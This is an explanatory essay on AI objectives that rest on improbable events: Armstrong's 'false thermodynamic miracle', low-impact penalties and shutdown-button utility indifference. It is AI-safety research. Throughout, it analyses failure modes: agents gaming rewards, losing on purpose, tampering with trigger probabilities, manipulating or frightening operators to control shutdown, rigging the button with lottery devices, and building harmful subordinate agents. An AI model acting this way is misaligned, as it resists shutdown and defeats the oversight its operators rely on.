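# AI objectives that depend on beliefs about very unlikely events, and how fragile they are

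## How an objective can rest on an unlikely event

An artificial agent's goals can depend almost entirely on an event that the agent considers nearly impossible. Some designers intend this. One proposed AI cares only about worlds in which a physical miracle occurred, and its designer plans to use that narrow concern to steer it. The dependence can also be unintended. An agent that weighs outcomes by their probability may encounter a stake so large that a tiny chance of winning it outweighs everything else the agent could do. In both cases, the agent's behaviour depends on a probability such as one in a billion, which nobody can check by waiting to see how often the event occurs.

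An unlikely event can affect an agent's choices through expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. A utility is a score for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. An agent that follows the theory takes the action with the highest total. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen (2025) compares two charities. The first saves one person for certain. The second has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each life counts as one unit of utility, the first has an expected utility of 1 and the second has 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. An expected-utility maximiser therefore gives to the second charity, even though it knows this will probably save no one.

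### Constant utility, huge stakes and cut-offs

Let X be the unlikely event, or trigger event, and let p be the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent's choice can depend on X in three different ways.

A designer can fix the agent's utility at a constant C in every world where X does not happen, and let it vary with the agent's actions only where X does. The expected utility of an action a is then

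p × u(a) + (1 − p) × C

where u(a) is the utility of a if X happens. The term with C is the same for every action, so a comparison of a with another action b leaves only p × [u(a) − u(b)]. As long as p is above zero, it shrinks every such difference by the same factor and cannot change which action comes out ahead. It cancels. The agent can sincerely believe that X has odds of one in a billion and still choose exactly as it would if it were certain of X.

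Armstrong and O'Rourke proved a general version of this in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) and named the effect "effective disbelief". In their example, an agent convinced that a coin will land tails would bet on tails at any odds. An agent without that conviction would do the same if it received a fixed reward whenever the coin landed heads, because losing the bet wouldn't reduce its reward.

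With a huge stake, p does not cancel, but the size of the prize makes up for how small p is. Kosonen extends the charity example down to a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives, which again comes to ten lives in expectation and so beats saving one life for sure. The best-known case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a vast reward for a small payment. Fanaticism is the view that for any modest sure gain and any tiny probability, there is some prize big enough that the tiny chance of winning it is better than the sure gain. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that avoiding this view brings severe problems too. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, frames the dispute as whether someone should give up any finite amount for a tiny chance of a large enough gain.

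Some theorists would rather ignore such events by treating every probability below a threshold as zero. Changes in the estimate of p then have no effect below the threshold, but a small change that crosses it can have an enormous effect. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁸ and the prize is 10¹² units. If the estimate rises from 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, the value the agent places on the chance jumps from zero to 11,000 units.

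### Leaks

The cancellation in the constant-utility design requires the utility to be exactly constant when X does not happen. Real objectives may have a leak, which is any remaining difference in utility between outcomes where X does not happen. For example, a designer might leave in a small reward for saving electricity, so the agent's actions would still slightly affect its utility in those outcomes.

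How small a leak has to be is easy to work out. (This calculation, like the other one-in-a-billion figures below, is this text's own.) For two actions, let the stake S be the difference between their utilities if X happens, and let L be the leak, the difference between their utilities if X does not. When neither action affects p, the agent's preference for one over the other is

p × S + (1 − p) × L

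If p is 10⁻⁹ and the stake is 1 unit, the part of the preference that the designer cares about is worth 10⁻⁹ in expectation. A leak of 10⁻⁸ in the opposite direction is worth almost exactly 10⁻⁸, ten times as much, so it decides the choice. An agent meant to devote itself to the worlds where X happened would save electricity instead. The designer has to keep the leak below about a billionth of the stake to preserve the intended ordering, and this limit shrinks in proportion to p.

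A leak also makes the decision depend on the value of p. If L is exactly zero, the agent makes the same choice for any estimate of p above zero. If L is 10⁻⁸ of the stake and favors the opposite choice, the decision flips when p crosses roughly 10⁻⁸, so the agent behaves one way at p = 10⁻⁹ and the other way at p = 10⁻⁷.

### Events the agent can influence

So far, we have assumed that the agent can estimate p but not influence it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise. Their theorem on effective disbelief holds only for unriggable events.

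Let C be 0, and let u run from 0 for doing nothing useful to 1 for doing the intended job perfectly. At p = 10⁻⁹, doing the job perfectly is worth 10⁻⁹ in expected utility. Suppose the agent can also raise p to 10⁻⁶. If it does the job perfectly in either case, the extra probability is worth (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁹) × 1, or 999 times the original value of the job, so an agent that had to choose between working and tampering would tamper.

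If X is unriggable, the value of the constant C doesn't matter, and a designer could pick 0 or a million. If X is riggable, the agent's gain from a change in p is the size of the change multiplied by (u − C). The agent therefore benefits from making X more likely when C is below the utility it expects if X happens, and less likely when C is above it. The incentive to raise p can be much larger than the incentive to lower it, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ can rise almost to 1 but can fall by only 10⁻⁹. For an agent that does its job perfectly, lowering p to zero gains only 10⁻⁹ when C is 2, about what the job is worth, and a thousand times that when C is 1,001. The incentive to change p disappears only when C equals the expected u. Utility indifference, a family of methods for safely switching an agent off or changing its goals, works by making the two equal.

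An AI can gain from rigging its objective even when the odds involved are ordinary. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out "over 18" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It loses a point for asking to see an ID, and another if a human spot check, which covers 1% of attendees, finds that it misjudged someone. At the bar it earns a point for serving a customer with a wristband and loses one for serving a customer without. Half the attendees are adults, and appearances are right two times in three. If the robot judges honestly by appearance, its expected score is 149/300, just under 0.5 per attendee. If it gives everyone a wristband, it scores 0.99. The wristbands were meant to show the robot whom to serve, but it scores higher by giving them to everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding the robot according to whether the customer *would* have had a wristband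 if the robot had always checked IDs, which the robot's actions can't change. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

An agent can still manipulate its reward when the probability of the event that the reward depends on is fixed. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and it earns a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance that its reward favours white is one half either way, so by the definition the agent has not rigged the reward. But because losing is much easier than winning, the agent reverses the reward and loses on purpose. The reversal changes the worlds in which the reward favours white without changing the probability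 that it does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, uninfluenceability, under which the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but cannot affect.

### Drift, miscalibration and manipulation

Even when X itself is beyond the agent's reach, the agent's estimate of it can go wrong.

Drift is a gradual change in the estimate that the designer did not plan for. A monitoring agent might start with a probability of 10⁻⁹ for some total failure, read a year of ambiguous logs, and end up at 10⁻⁷ although nobody changed its settings. Miscalibration is a mismatch between the probabilities an agent states and how often the events occur, as when it gives a probability of one in a million to each of many thousands of events and one in a thousand of them happens. Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to change the estimate or the real probability.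 Someone might forge reports that X has occurred to change the estimate, or the agent might tamper with the device that produces X to change the real probability.

Miscalibration is a particular problem for designers who try to cancel an agent's incentives by calculation. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities, and they note that where its estimates differ, the designer must use the agent's estimates. A correction computed from the true probabilities would not exactly cancel the incentive as the agent calculates it.

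### Who can expect a belief to move

It might seem that a well-built agent would at least be immune to drift, and in one sense this is right. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the short derivation. For a hypothesis H and possible evidence E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The left-hand side is the agent's current belief, and the right-hand side is the average of the beliefs it might hold after investigating, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. Because the two are equal, an agent that updates consistently by Bayes' rule cannot expect any investigation to raise or lower its confidence on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

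An agent can often predict which way its estimate will move, even though the expected change is zero. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Demski, 2019) points out that people often misstate the result as "you cannot predict which way you will update". The difference between predicting the direction and predicting the average is largest for rare events. Suppose an alarm always sounds if X has happened, and sounds by accident one time in a million if it has not. An agent that assigns X a probability of p = 10⁻⁹ is almost sure that it will hear nothing and that its estimate will fall to zero. About once in a million times, it will hear the alarm and its estimate will rise to roughly one in a thousand. Weighted by their probabilities, the small fall and the large rise cancel exactly.

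That guarantee covers only the agent's own expectations. An outsider who forges the alarm knows that it will sound, and can plan on the leap to one in a thousand. An outsider who starts from a different belief can also expect the agent's belief to shift, without forging anything. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) proved that, under standard conditions, when two Bayesians disagree, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own. Suppose an operator puts X at 10⁻⁶, the agent puts it at 10⁻⁹, and the agent runs a perfect test. The operator expects the agent to end up certain of X with probability 10⁻⁶ and certain of its absence otherwise. The operator therefore expects the agent's probability for X to average 10⁻⁶ after the test, a thousand times its current value, while the agent expects no change on average. People reason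 partly in this way. In experiments on everyday and political statements, reported in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), participants predicted no average shift in someone who shared their prior belief and a shift toward their own belief in someone who did not, though they barely adjusted for how accurate the information was.

An outsider can also steer a perfectly rational agent without disagreeing with it or lying to it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge who both think the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report its result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result comes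 up 60% of the time and raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 50%, so she convicts. A clearing result lowers it to zero. The test raises the conviction rate from zero to 60%, even though the judge's average belief in guilt is still 30%.

The same method works on any agent whose choice changes at a particular value of p. If a leak or a threshold sets that value at 10⁻⁸ and the agent starts with p at 10⁻⁹, whoever designs its evidence can raise p to 10⁻⁸ one time in ten.

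Actual AI systems do not meet the Bayesian standard. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and academic paper reviews. A separate model scored the belief expressed in each answer as the reasoning progressed, and a regression measured how well the starting belief predicted the change. The slope would be zero for a consistent Bayesian. With step-by-step reasoning, it was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so beliefs tended to move further toward the side the model already favoured. The average slope on forecasting questions was only 0.037 per reasoning step, but such steps can add up. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the questions did not involve one-in-a-billion events. Still, it is hard to see why an estimate of 10⁻⁹ would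 be more stable than an ordinary forecast.

### Being wrong about the world in which X happened

An agent can have p exactly right and still be badly wrong about what follows if X occurs. In the constant-utility design this is the more serious error, because an error in p doesn't change how the plans rank. Suppose the agent believes that, given X, plan A would score 0.9 and plan B 0.4, when A would actually score 0.2. It picks A at every positive value of p. Experience will rarely correct the mistake, since X almost never happens. When the objective relies on a huge stake instead, overestimating the prize tenfold distorts the choice as much as overestimating the probability tenfold.

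The wording of the trigger alone can produce this error. The alarm in the earlier example always sounds if X has happened and sounds one time in a million if it has not. A designer who needs a trigger that a machine can detect might make the agent's utility depend on the alarm instead of on X. The designer has in mind a world where X, a one-in-a-billion event, has happened. But the alarm has malfunctioned in about 999 of every 1,000 worlds where it sounds, so the agent will plan for those worlds instead.

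## An AI that cares only about worlds where a miracle occurred

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a concrete version of the constant-utility design around 2015. He wanted an AI to act as if an event were almost certain, even though its designers knew it was almost impossible. The designers couldn't lie to the AI, because it would be much cleverer than they were and would know everything they knew. It also had to respond sensibly when the event didn't happen, as everyone expected. Armstrong's solution leaves the AI's beliefs true and changes only what it values. He called the result a "false thermodynamic miracle".

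### The wire in the gas

A wire runs through a noisy gas and carries a signal to a second AI. The second AI switches on only if it receives one particular string of 100 binary digits, the ON code, and erases itself if it receives any other string. The designers send the ON code, which almost certainly gets through. But there is a tiny probability, ε, that the randomly moving gas molecules wipe out the signal and write a random one in its place. That coincidence is the thermodynamic miracle, and it serves as the trigger event X. Armstrong assumes that the first AI cannot cause a miracle or make one more likely.

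The designers give the first AI a utility that is constant in every world without a miracle at that spot on the wire, so its actions affect its utility only if a miracle occurred. In that case the second AI receives 100 random digits, and the chance that they match the ON code is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The first AI therefore plans as if ON will not arrive, even though it fully expects ON to arrive.

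| What happens on the wire | Probability | Do the first AI's actions affect its utility? |
|---|---|---|
| No miracle, and ON arrives | 1 − ε | No |
| A miracle writes some other code | ε × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | Yes |
| A miracle happens to write ON again | ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Yes |

Suppose the first AI must choose between a plan it can carry out alone and a plan that needs the second AI's help. If the second AI stays off, the solo plan scores 0.8 and the joint plan 0.1. If the second AI wakes, the solo plan scores 0.5 and the joint plan 1. An ordinary agent, nearly sure that the second AI will wake, would pick the joint plan. Armstrong's agent compares the plans only in worlds with a miracle, where the second AI wakes in only about one case in 10³⁰, so it picks the solo plan.

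A designer could make the AI act on almost any false assumption, without believing it, by changing what the wire is connected to.

### After the code arrives

When ON arrives, the agent cannot tell whether the signal came through untouched or a miracle replaced it with an identical one. In the first case, nothing the agent does affects its utility, so it acts as if a miracle had rewritten ON as ON. The second AI is awake in that world, so the agent switches from the solo plan to the joint one. It keeps working because it never rules the miracle out, and any probability above zero is enough. One early reader of the proposal had expected the agent to stop at this point, reasoning that there had evidently been no miracle.

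The agent can foresee this reversal, yet it hardly prepares for it. It will reverse course with a probability of about 1 − ε, but only ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of that probability comes from worlds where its actions count. It will stay on course with a probability of ε × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰), and its actions count in all of those worlds. Suppose it owns tools that are worth 0.5 units if the second AI wakes and nothing otherwise. Before the signal goes out, it would swap them for anything worth more than about 4 × 10⁻³¹ units in the case where the second AI stays off. The second AI would then almost certainly wake, and the agent would lack the tools to work with it. The agent is consistent, because it gave the tools the same tiny weight all along. The designers bear the loss, since they will almost certainly be in a world without a miracle.

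### The theorem behind the design

This agent behaves exactly like one with a false belief, the effect that Armstrong and O'Rourke call effective disbelief. Their proof compares the two agents directly. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and let π be a policy, a rule for choosing actions. An agent that falsely believes in X takes the true probabilities of all complete histories, deletes the histories without X, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If R is its reward, it values a policy at

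V_X(π, h) = [sum over complete histories of R × I_X × P(history given h and π)] ÷ P(X given h)

where I_X is 1 if X happened in that history and 0 if it did not. An agent with true beliefs and a constant reward c in every history without X values the same policy at

V(π, h) = c × P(not-X given h) + P(X given h) × V_X(π, h)

V equals V_X multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Neither number depends on the policy, so the two agents rank all policies in the same order. This is the paper's Theorem 13, stated there in terms of the event that the agent is meant to disbelieve, which here is the absence of a miracle.

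The proof requires X to be unriggable after every possible history, not just at the start, so the equivalence still holds after ON arrives. By then P(X given h) has fallen from ε to about ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but it is still the same for every policy. The two agents differ only if P(X given h) reaches exactly zero. The agent with the false belief must then divide by zero, while the agent with true beliefs values every policy at c and so has no reason to prefer any of them.

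The paper applies the theorem to its wristband robot by counting the robot's reward only when a human checks the customer's ID, which has a probability of 1%. The human then takes back any wristband the robot gave to a minor, and the robot loses a point, so it no longer benefits from giving everyone a wristband. Asking for every ID itself would lose the robot 1/100 of a point in expectation, compared with 1/300 for judging by appearance. The robot therefore judges by appearance, and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

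Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning to use the agent's own probabilities matters less here, because a constant reward contains no probabilities for the designers to miscalculate. But the agent's model must still treat the event as unriggable. Suppose nothing can make a miracle more likely, but the agent believes that heating the gas would raise the probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸. If c is 0, heating the gas appears to make its job a hundred times more valuable, so the agent will put its effort into heating the gas.

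A milder version of the method does depend on the size of the estimate. *Utility vs Probability* discusses how to make an AI act as if the odds of an event it cannot affect had doubled, without giving it a false belief that might not last. This can be done by doubling the AI's utility in worlds where the event happens. By the same logic, if an agent gives X a probability of 10⁻⁹, a designer could multiply its utility in X-worlds by 10⁹ so that it acts as if X had even odds. If its estimate then rises to 10⁻⁷, it will act as if X were 99% likely. An agent whose utility is constant in worlds without X acts as if it were certain of X at either estimate.

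### Rounding and leaks

The algebra works for any positive probability, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision. If ε is 10⁻²⁰, the weight that remains after ON arrives is about 8 × 10⁻⁵¹. The smallest positive number in the common single-precision format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the weight to zero. Every action then has the same expected utility, and the agent's choice depends on how its program breaks ties, just when it was supposed to start cooperating with the second AI. With a 100-digit code, single precision fails for any ε below about 10⁻¹⁵. A 40-digit code would help because the remaining weight would be 9 × 10⁻³³, which is large enough for single precision to store. A random string would match that code about once in a trillion times, which is still rare enough for the agent to plan as if ON will not arrive.

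The value of the constant C makes no difference in the theorem, but it can matter in code because of rounding. Double precision can store numbers far smaller than 10⁻⁵¹, but near 1, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. If C is 1, a program that adds up the expected utility of each action computes 1 plus something around 10⁻²⁰ and gets exactly 1 for every action, even before the signal goes out. If C is 0, the differences between actions are preserved.

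A programmer could avoid both problems by having the agent calculate directly with probabilities conditional on the miracle, but that brings back the division by zero if the agent ever becomes certain that no miracle will occur. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), an earlier paper on controlling an AI by adjusting its utility, described the same failure and recommended using a quantum measurement as the random event. A clever enough AI might work out in advance how an ordinary coin will land, but the probability of a quantum outcome should stay fixed. The gas may be less reliable, because an AI that could measure the molecules well enough might conclude that no miracle was coming.

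A leak would cause trouble well before rounding did. Suppose the designers left in a reward of 10⁻³⁰ for saving electricity, which the agent receives even without a miracle. Before the signal goes out, the choice between the solo plan and the joint plan is worth about 7 × 10⁻²¹ to the agent, so the leak is negligible. After ON arrives, that choice is worth only about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹, and the leak is more than 10²⁰ times larger. The agent would work on its task until ON arrived and then switch to saving electricity, so tests run before the signal would not show the problem.

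### Which miracles count

The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how a miracle is defined, though Armstrong regarded the definition as a practical detail, less important than any flaw in the theory. The gas can overwrite all 100 digits only through an enormous coincidence. A much smaller one is enough to scramble a single digit, and ON then survives half the time. If the definition includes one-digit accidents, worlds with those accidents will make up nearly all the worlds the agent cares about, and it will act as if ON had about an even chance of arriving.

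Another reader worried about a miracle that happens just after the code and replaces a blank stretch of signal with an identical blank stretch. Suppose that such a miracle counts and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, while a full overwriting has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The agent will then put 99.999% of its weight on worlds where ON arrived safely. Armstrong's wording, which refers to a miracle at "the point of interest", would exclude this case if the designers also fixed the exact time and the number of digits.

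Armstrong also sketched a version without a miracle. A predictor asks the agent how probable it considers each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible codes, then sends the one the agent rates least likely, breaking ties by choosing the first in numerical order. Rating one code above the others guarantees the predictor will not send it, so an accurate agent has to rate them all equally. The designers can then work out that the predictor will send a string of zeros, although the agent can give that string a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Armstrong trusted this version less. It fails if the agent doesn't spread its probabilities exactly evenly or finds a way around the limits on its computation.

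The definition must also exclude anything the agent could bring about itself. If a miracle means only that the outgoing signal has a different origin from the incoming one, an agent that can cut the wire and attach its own transmitter can produce a miracle whenever it likes. A low value of the constant C is then dangerous because it gives the agent a strong reason to do so. If the agent can't influence whether a miracle occurs, C doesn't affect its choices, so C need not be low for the agent to act, contrary to what some readers had assumed.

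Another objection was that an AI with this utility function is dangerous to build. It would sacrifice anything in the ordinary world for the slightest gain in the miraculous one, and it might try to escape from a sealed test environment. A defender replied that the original AI, if it really held the false belief, would have the same reasons to escape, and that hiding a test from an AI is a separate problem. This reply addresses escape but not the sacrifice of the ordinary world. The agent gives no weight to that world, which is almost certainly the one that exists, and for the same reason it accepts ruinous bets. People have some protection while the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, because it has to act the same way in both. They lose that protection if the agent learns to tell the worlds apart or builds a machine that can.

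### People who witness the miracle

An agent that cares only about worlds where a miracle occurred has to predict how people would behave in them. In such a world, the designers have sent the ON code through a channel that fails perhaps once in 10²⁰ attempts, and the second AI has not turned on. They might conclude that their understanding of physics is badly wrong and do something drastic, or they might just send the code again. The agent plans around whichever reaction it expects, even if that expectation is wrong.

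Armstrong proposed a remedy in *Humans get different counterfactuals*. The start signal first passes through a stage that lets it through 99% of the time, and then through the stage that fails with probability ε. People cannot tell which stage blocked a signal, so when one fails to arrive they will blame the first stage, and they will be right with a probability of about 1 − 100ε. If ε is 10⁻²⁰, the chance that a miracle blocked the missing signal is about 10⁻¹⁸. People will react as they would to an ordinary one-in-a-hundred failure, which they could plan for in advance, for example by committing not to try again immediately. The AI can know about both stages and still care only about the rare one, so the arrangement has to fool only the people.

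This seems to be an improvement, partly because failures at the first stage would happen often enough for designers to see how people respond to them. The drawback is that the signal fails to get through one time in a hundred. Armstrong notes that the method is unusable if a blocked signal would be a disaster.

### Comparing the world with one where the AI stayed off

The same wire appears in a proposal for limiting how much an AI changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the worry that a powerful AI with an innocent goal could pursue it destructively. An AI that wants to filter spam could shut down the internet. They therefore subtract a penalty from its utility:

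U = u − μ × R

Here u is the AI's utility from its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ is the weight given to impact. The designers bound u but not R, so that no success at the task can outweigh a large enough impact.

To measure its impact, the AI needs a world to compare with, and Armstrong and Levinstein choose the one in which it never turned on. The AI's start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal and leaving the AI off. The AI estimates what the world would be like given that the signal got through and given that it did not, and R measures the difference. A conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is, so the designers can make a blocked signal extremely rare and still use the AI nearly every time. For the same reason, drift in the AI's estimate of how often the gas blocks a signal would do no harm.

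The paper offers several versions of R. One tracks millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest gap in probability that the AI's being on makes to any combination of readings:

R = the maximum, over all combinations w, of |P(w given on) − P(w given off)|

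An AI that took over the world would probably disturb some of these quantities on the way. A second version considers many different utility functions and measures how much it would matter, by the standards of each, to learn whether the AI was on. A third concerns detection. It gives an ideal reasoner randomly chosen facts about the world some decades later and records what share of the facts it needs before the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. An AI with little impact leaves few traces, so the reasoner needs a larger share. (A designer would have to reverse the sign of this measure before subtracting it as a penalty.)

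Every version depends on the AI's beliefs about a world that almost never occurs. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. Suppose the AI believes there is a 90% chance of this, and that it would then carry out the same plan. If the plan guarantees a combination of readings that would never occur without the AI, the gap should be 1. The AI instead computes |1 − 0.9| = 0.1 and penalises itself a tenth as much as it should.

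An error in the other direction could be worse. Suppose the AI believes that people would panic at a blocked signal, and that their panic would have a 30% chance of crashing the Shanghai exchange. If the AI does nothing and the market stays calm, it sees a gap of 0.3 between the two worlds. It could close the gap by causing a crash with a probability of 30%. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box, mainly so that people outside cannot see whether it is on. That should make the two worlds more alike, but it would not correct the AI's beliefs about them.

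The AI could also corrupt the comparison by modifying itself. It calculates R with its own probability estimates, so rewriting the part of itself that produces them may change the penalty too. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the argument that an AI committed to low impact would take care to preserve that commitment, but they do not find it fully reassuring. For instance, defining the estimator as the output of a particular box would give the AI a reason to tamper with the box.

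### Two AIs and a laser

A strict impact penalty would also rule out large benefits. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser that could deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by dividing the task between two AIs. One supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other its vertical coordinate, and each cares about its impact only in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser will miss anyway because it lacks the other coordinate, so giving a correct coordinate changes little. Each AI therefore gives its correct coordinate, even if it is highly confident that the other is on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

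The scheme works only while neither AI can see the other. Two robots that could see each other would each have to act as if the other were off while watching it work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect them to come up with complicated explanations for what they see, which would make their behaviour unpredictable. The AI beside the wire would have a similar problem if the gas contained a thermometer. A normal reading would be evidence against a miracle, but the AI would act as if the thermometer were faulty.

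Blindness does not make the scheme safe either. *high impact from low impact*, which describes the same pair of AIs, points out that one of them could build a subordinate agent that behaves well if the other AI is off and wildly if it is on. A sequel, *high impact from low impact continued*, calls this a critical flaw. The AI that builds the agent has no reason to avoid doing so, because it cares only about worlds where the other AI is off. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a plan under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on, which meets the low-impact condition perfectly. They would like to exclude rules that split the world so artificially, but found no easy way to distinguish them from natural ones.

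## A shutdown button the agent is indifferent to, and the bad bets that follow

An operator who finds a mistake in an AI's goals will want to switch it off or give it better ones. An AI that maximises expected utility has a reason to resist, because its current goal is less likely to be achieved once it stops pursuing it. Utility indifference is meant to remove that reason. The agent pursues one utility function until its operators press a button and another afterwards, and it gains nothing by causing or preventing the press. As in Armstrong's false miracle, the agent has true beliefs but acts as if it held a false one. However, Armstrong could assume the agent had no way to cause a miracle, and almost any agent can get a button pressed.

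### Paying the agent for being switched off

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) with a three-step model. The agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. The programmers supply two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is their first attempt to describe what they want, and it may be wrong. U_S rewards a safe shutdown, though it could instead be a corrected version of U_N. The programmers want an agent that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, builds only machines that also obey it, and otherwise maximises U_N.

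An agent scored by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does can still have an incentive to influence whether it is pressed. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 units, shutdown is worth 7, and the operators have a 50% chance of pressing the button. By giving up 1 unit of its normal work, the agent can distract them and cut that chance to 10%. Leaving them alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, and distracting them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, so it distracts them. If shutdown is worth 11, the agent would rather give up the unit to raise the chance of a press to 90%, perhaps by frightening the operators. In this example, setting the value of shutdown between 7.75 and 10.25 removes both incentives. The range shrinks towards 10 as manipulation takes less work, and the right value moves whenever the agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that was indifferent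 to the button will guard it after winning a lottery, because normal operation is then worth more.

Soares and colleagues therefore used a variation on a technique of Armstrong's that adjusts the value of shutdown automatically. If a is the agent's first action, its utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where

f(a) = E[U_N given no press and a] − E[U_S given a press and a]

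and E stands for an expected value. The first term of f pays the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second takes away what it expects to gain from shutting down. Because f depends only on the first action, it is a fixed amount by the time the agent chooses its second. After a press, the agent therefore maximises U_S and shuts down.

Before the press, the expected utility of the first action is

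P(no press) × E[U_N given no press and a] + P(press) × (E[U_S given a press and a] + f(a))

Substituting for f turns the bracket into E[U_N given no press and a]. That quantity now appears twice, multiplied by two probabilities that add up to 1, so

E[U given a] = E[U_N given no press and a]

The agent's objective no longer depends on the probability of a press, so the agent will not sacrifice anything to change it. It chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Its choices also stay the same if it badly misjudges how likely a press is.

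Errors in the correction itself are more serious, because the two expectations in f must be the agent's own. If the designers calculate that normal operation is worth 100 but the agent expects 120, the agent gains 20 by keeping the button unpressed.

An agent that acts as if nobody will press the button also has no reason to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the software for a fleet of construction machines. Making the machines obey a stop command lowers U_N by 0.01 units, while leaving the command out would lower U_S by a million units in a shutdown. The agent leaves it out, because its objective also subtracts the expected value of shutdown, which falls by the same million and cancels the loss. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein argued that Armstrong's original 2010 proposal has the same weakness, because it too subtracts the shutdown utility, so anything that makes shutdown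 go worse raises the agent's bonus.

### The infinite improbability drive

The agent cannot gain by changing the probability of a press, but it can gain by changing the circumstances in which the button is pressed. Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper, showed this with a lottery. Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 100 units, and a ticket costs 1 unit and has a one-in-ten-million chance of paying a million. The ticket is worth 0.1 units on average, so an ordinary agent would not buy it. The indifferent agent buys it and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 100 − 1 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,099, compared with 100 for ignoring the lottery.

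In 9,999,999 cases out of ten million, the agent loses its unit, shuts itself down and does none of its work. Its beliefs about the lottery are accurate, but it evaluates its plan only in the worlds where nobody presses the button, and it has arranged for the button to be pressed unless it wins. Yudkowsky called this trick an "infinite improbability drive" because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen.

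The device doesn't have to be very reliable. If it fails to press the button after one losing ticket in a thousand, then in most worlds where the button isn't pressed, the device has failed. The chance that the ticket won, given that the button wasn't pressed, is only about one in 10,000. But the agent still values the ticket at about 100 units, a thousand times its true value.

Soares and colleagues give a milder case, in which a coin toss brings the agent 10 units for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 units to the agent, while building a small arm that presses the button after tails is worth 10. They compare this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's complaint about decision theories that recommend an action because it would be good news, even if it does nothing to cause the good outcome. The agent also has the opposite incentive, to remove anything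 that would cause a press after good news. If its operators were likely to shut it down after a great success, it would want to change the operators. And if it couldn't reach the button, it could commit to doing something destructive whenever it was disappointed, so that the operators would press the button for it.

These are all cases of the agent manipulating a riggable event, which the theorem on effective disbelief does not cover.

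Giving the two cases fixed weights doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent always gives 75% weight to what it expects if nobody presses the button and 25% to what it expects if somebody does, whatever the real odds. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which is a disaster by the standards of U_N, the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the chance of an impact were 25%. By the same method, it can act as if a lottery ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

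The weights could instead match the real probability of a press given the agent's own choice, but then the agent may have no stable choice. If it starts from a 10% chance of a press, committing to press on impact seems to cut the risk from the asteroid to 10%. But that commitment makes a press 99% likely. At 99%, the agent would rather press only if the asteroid misses. That makes a press 1% likely, so the agent goes back to preferring to press on impact.

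Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested having the agent evaluate each case as if something outside the world had set the button, which cuts the link between the button and its causes. A device that ties the button to an asteroid is then useless to the agent. But the agent would probably also ignore real links, such as operators' tendency to press the button when something has gone wrong.

### A random event between the button and the agent

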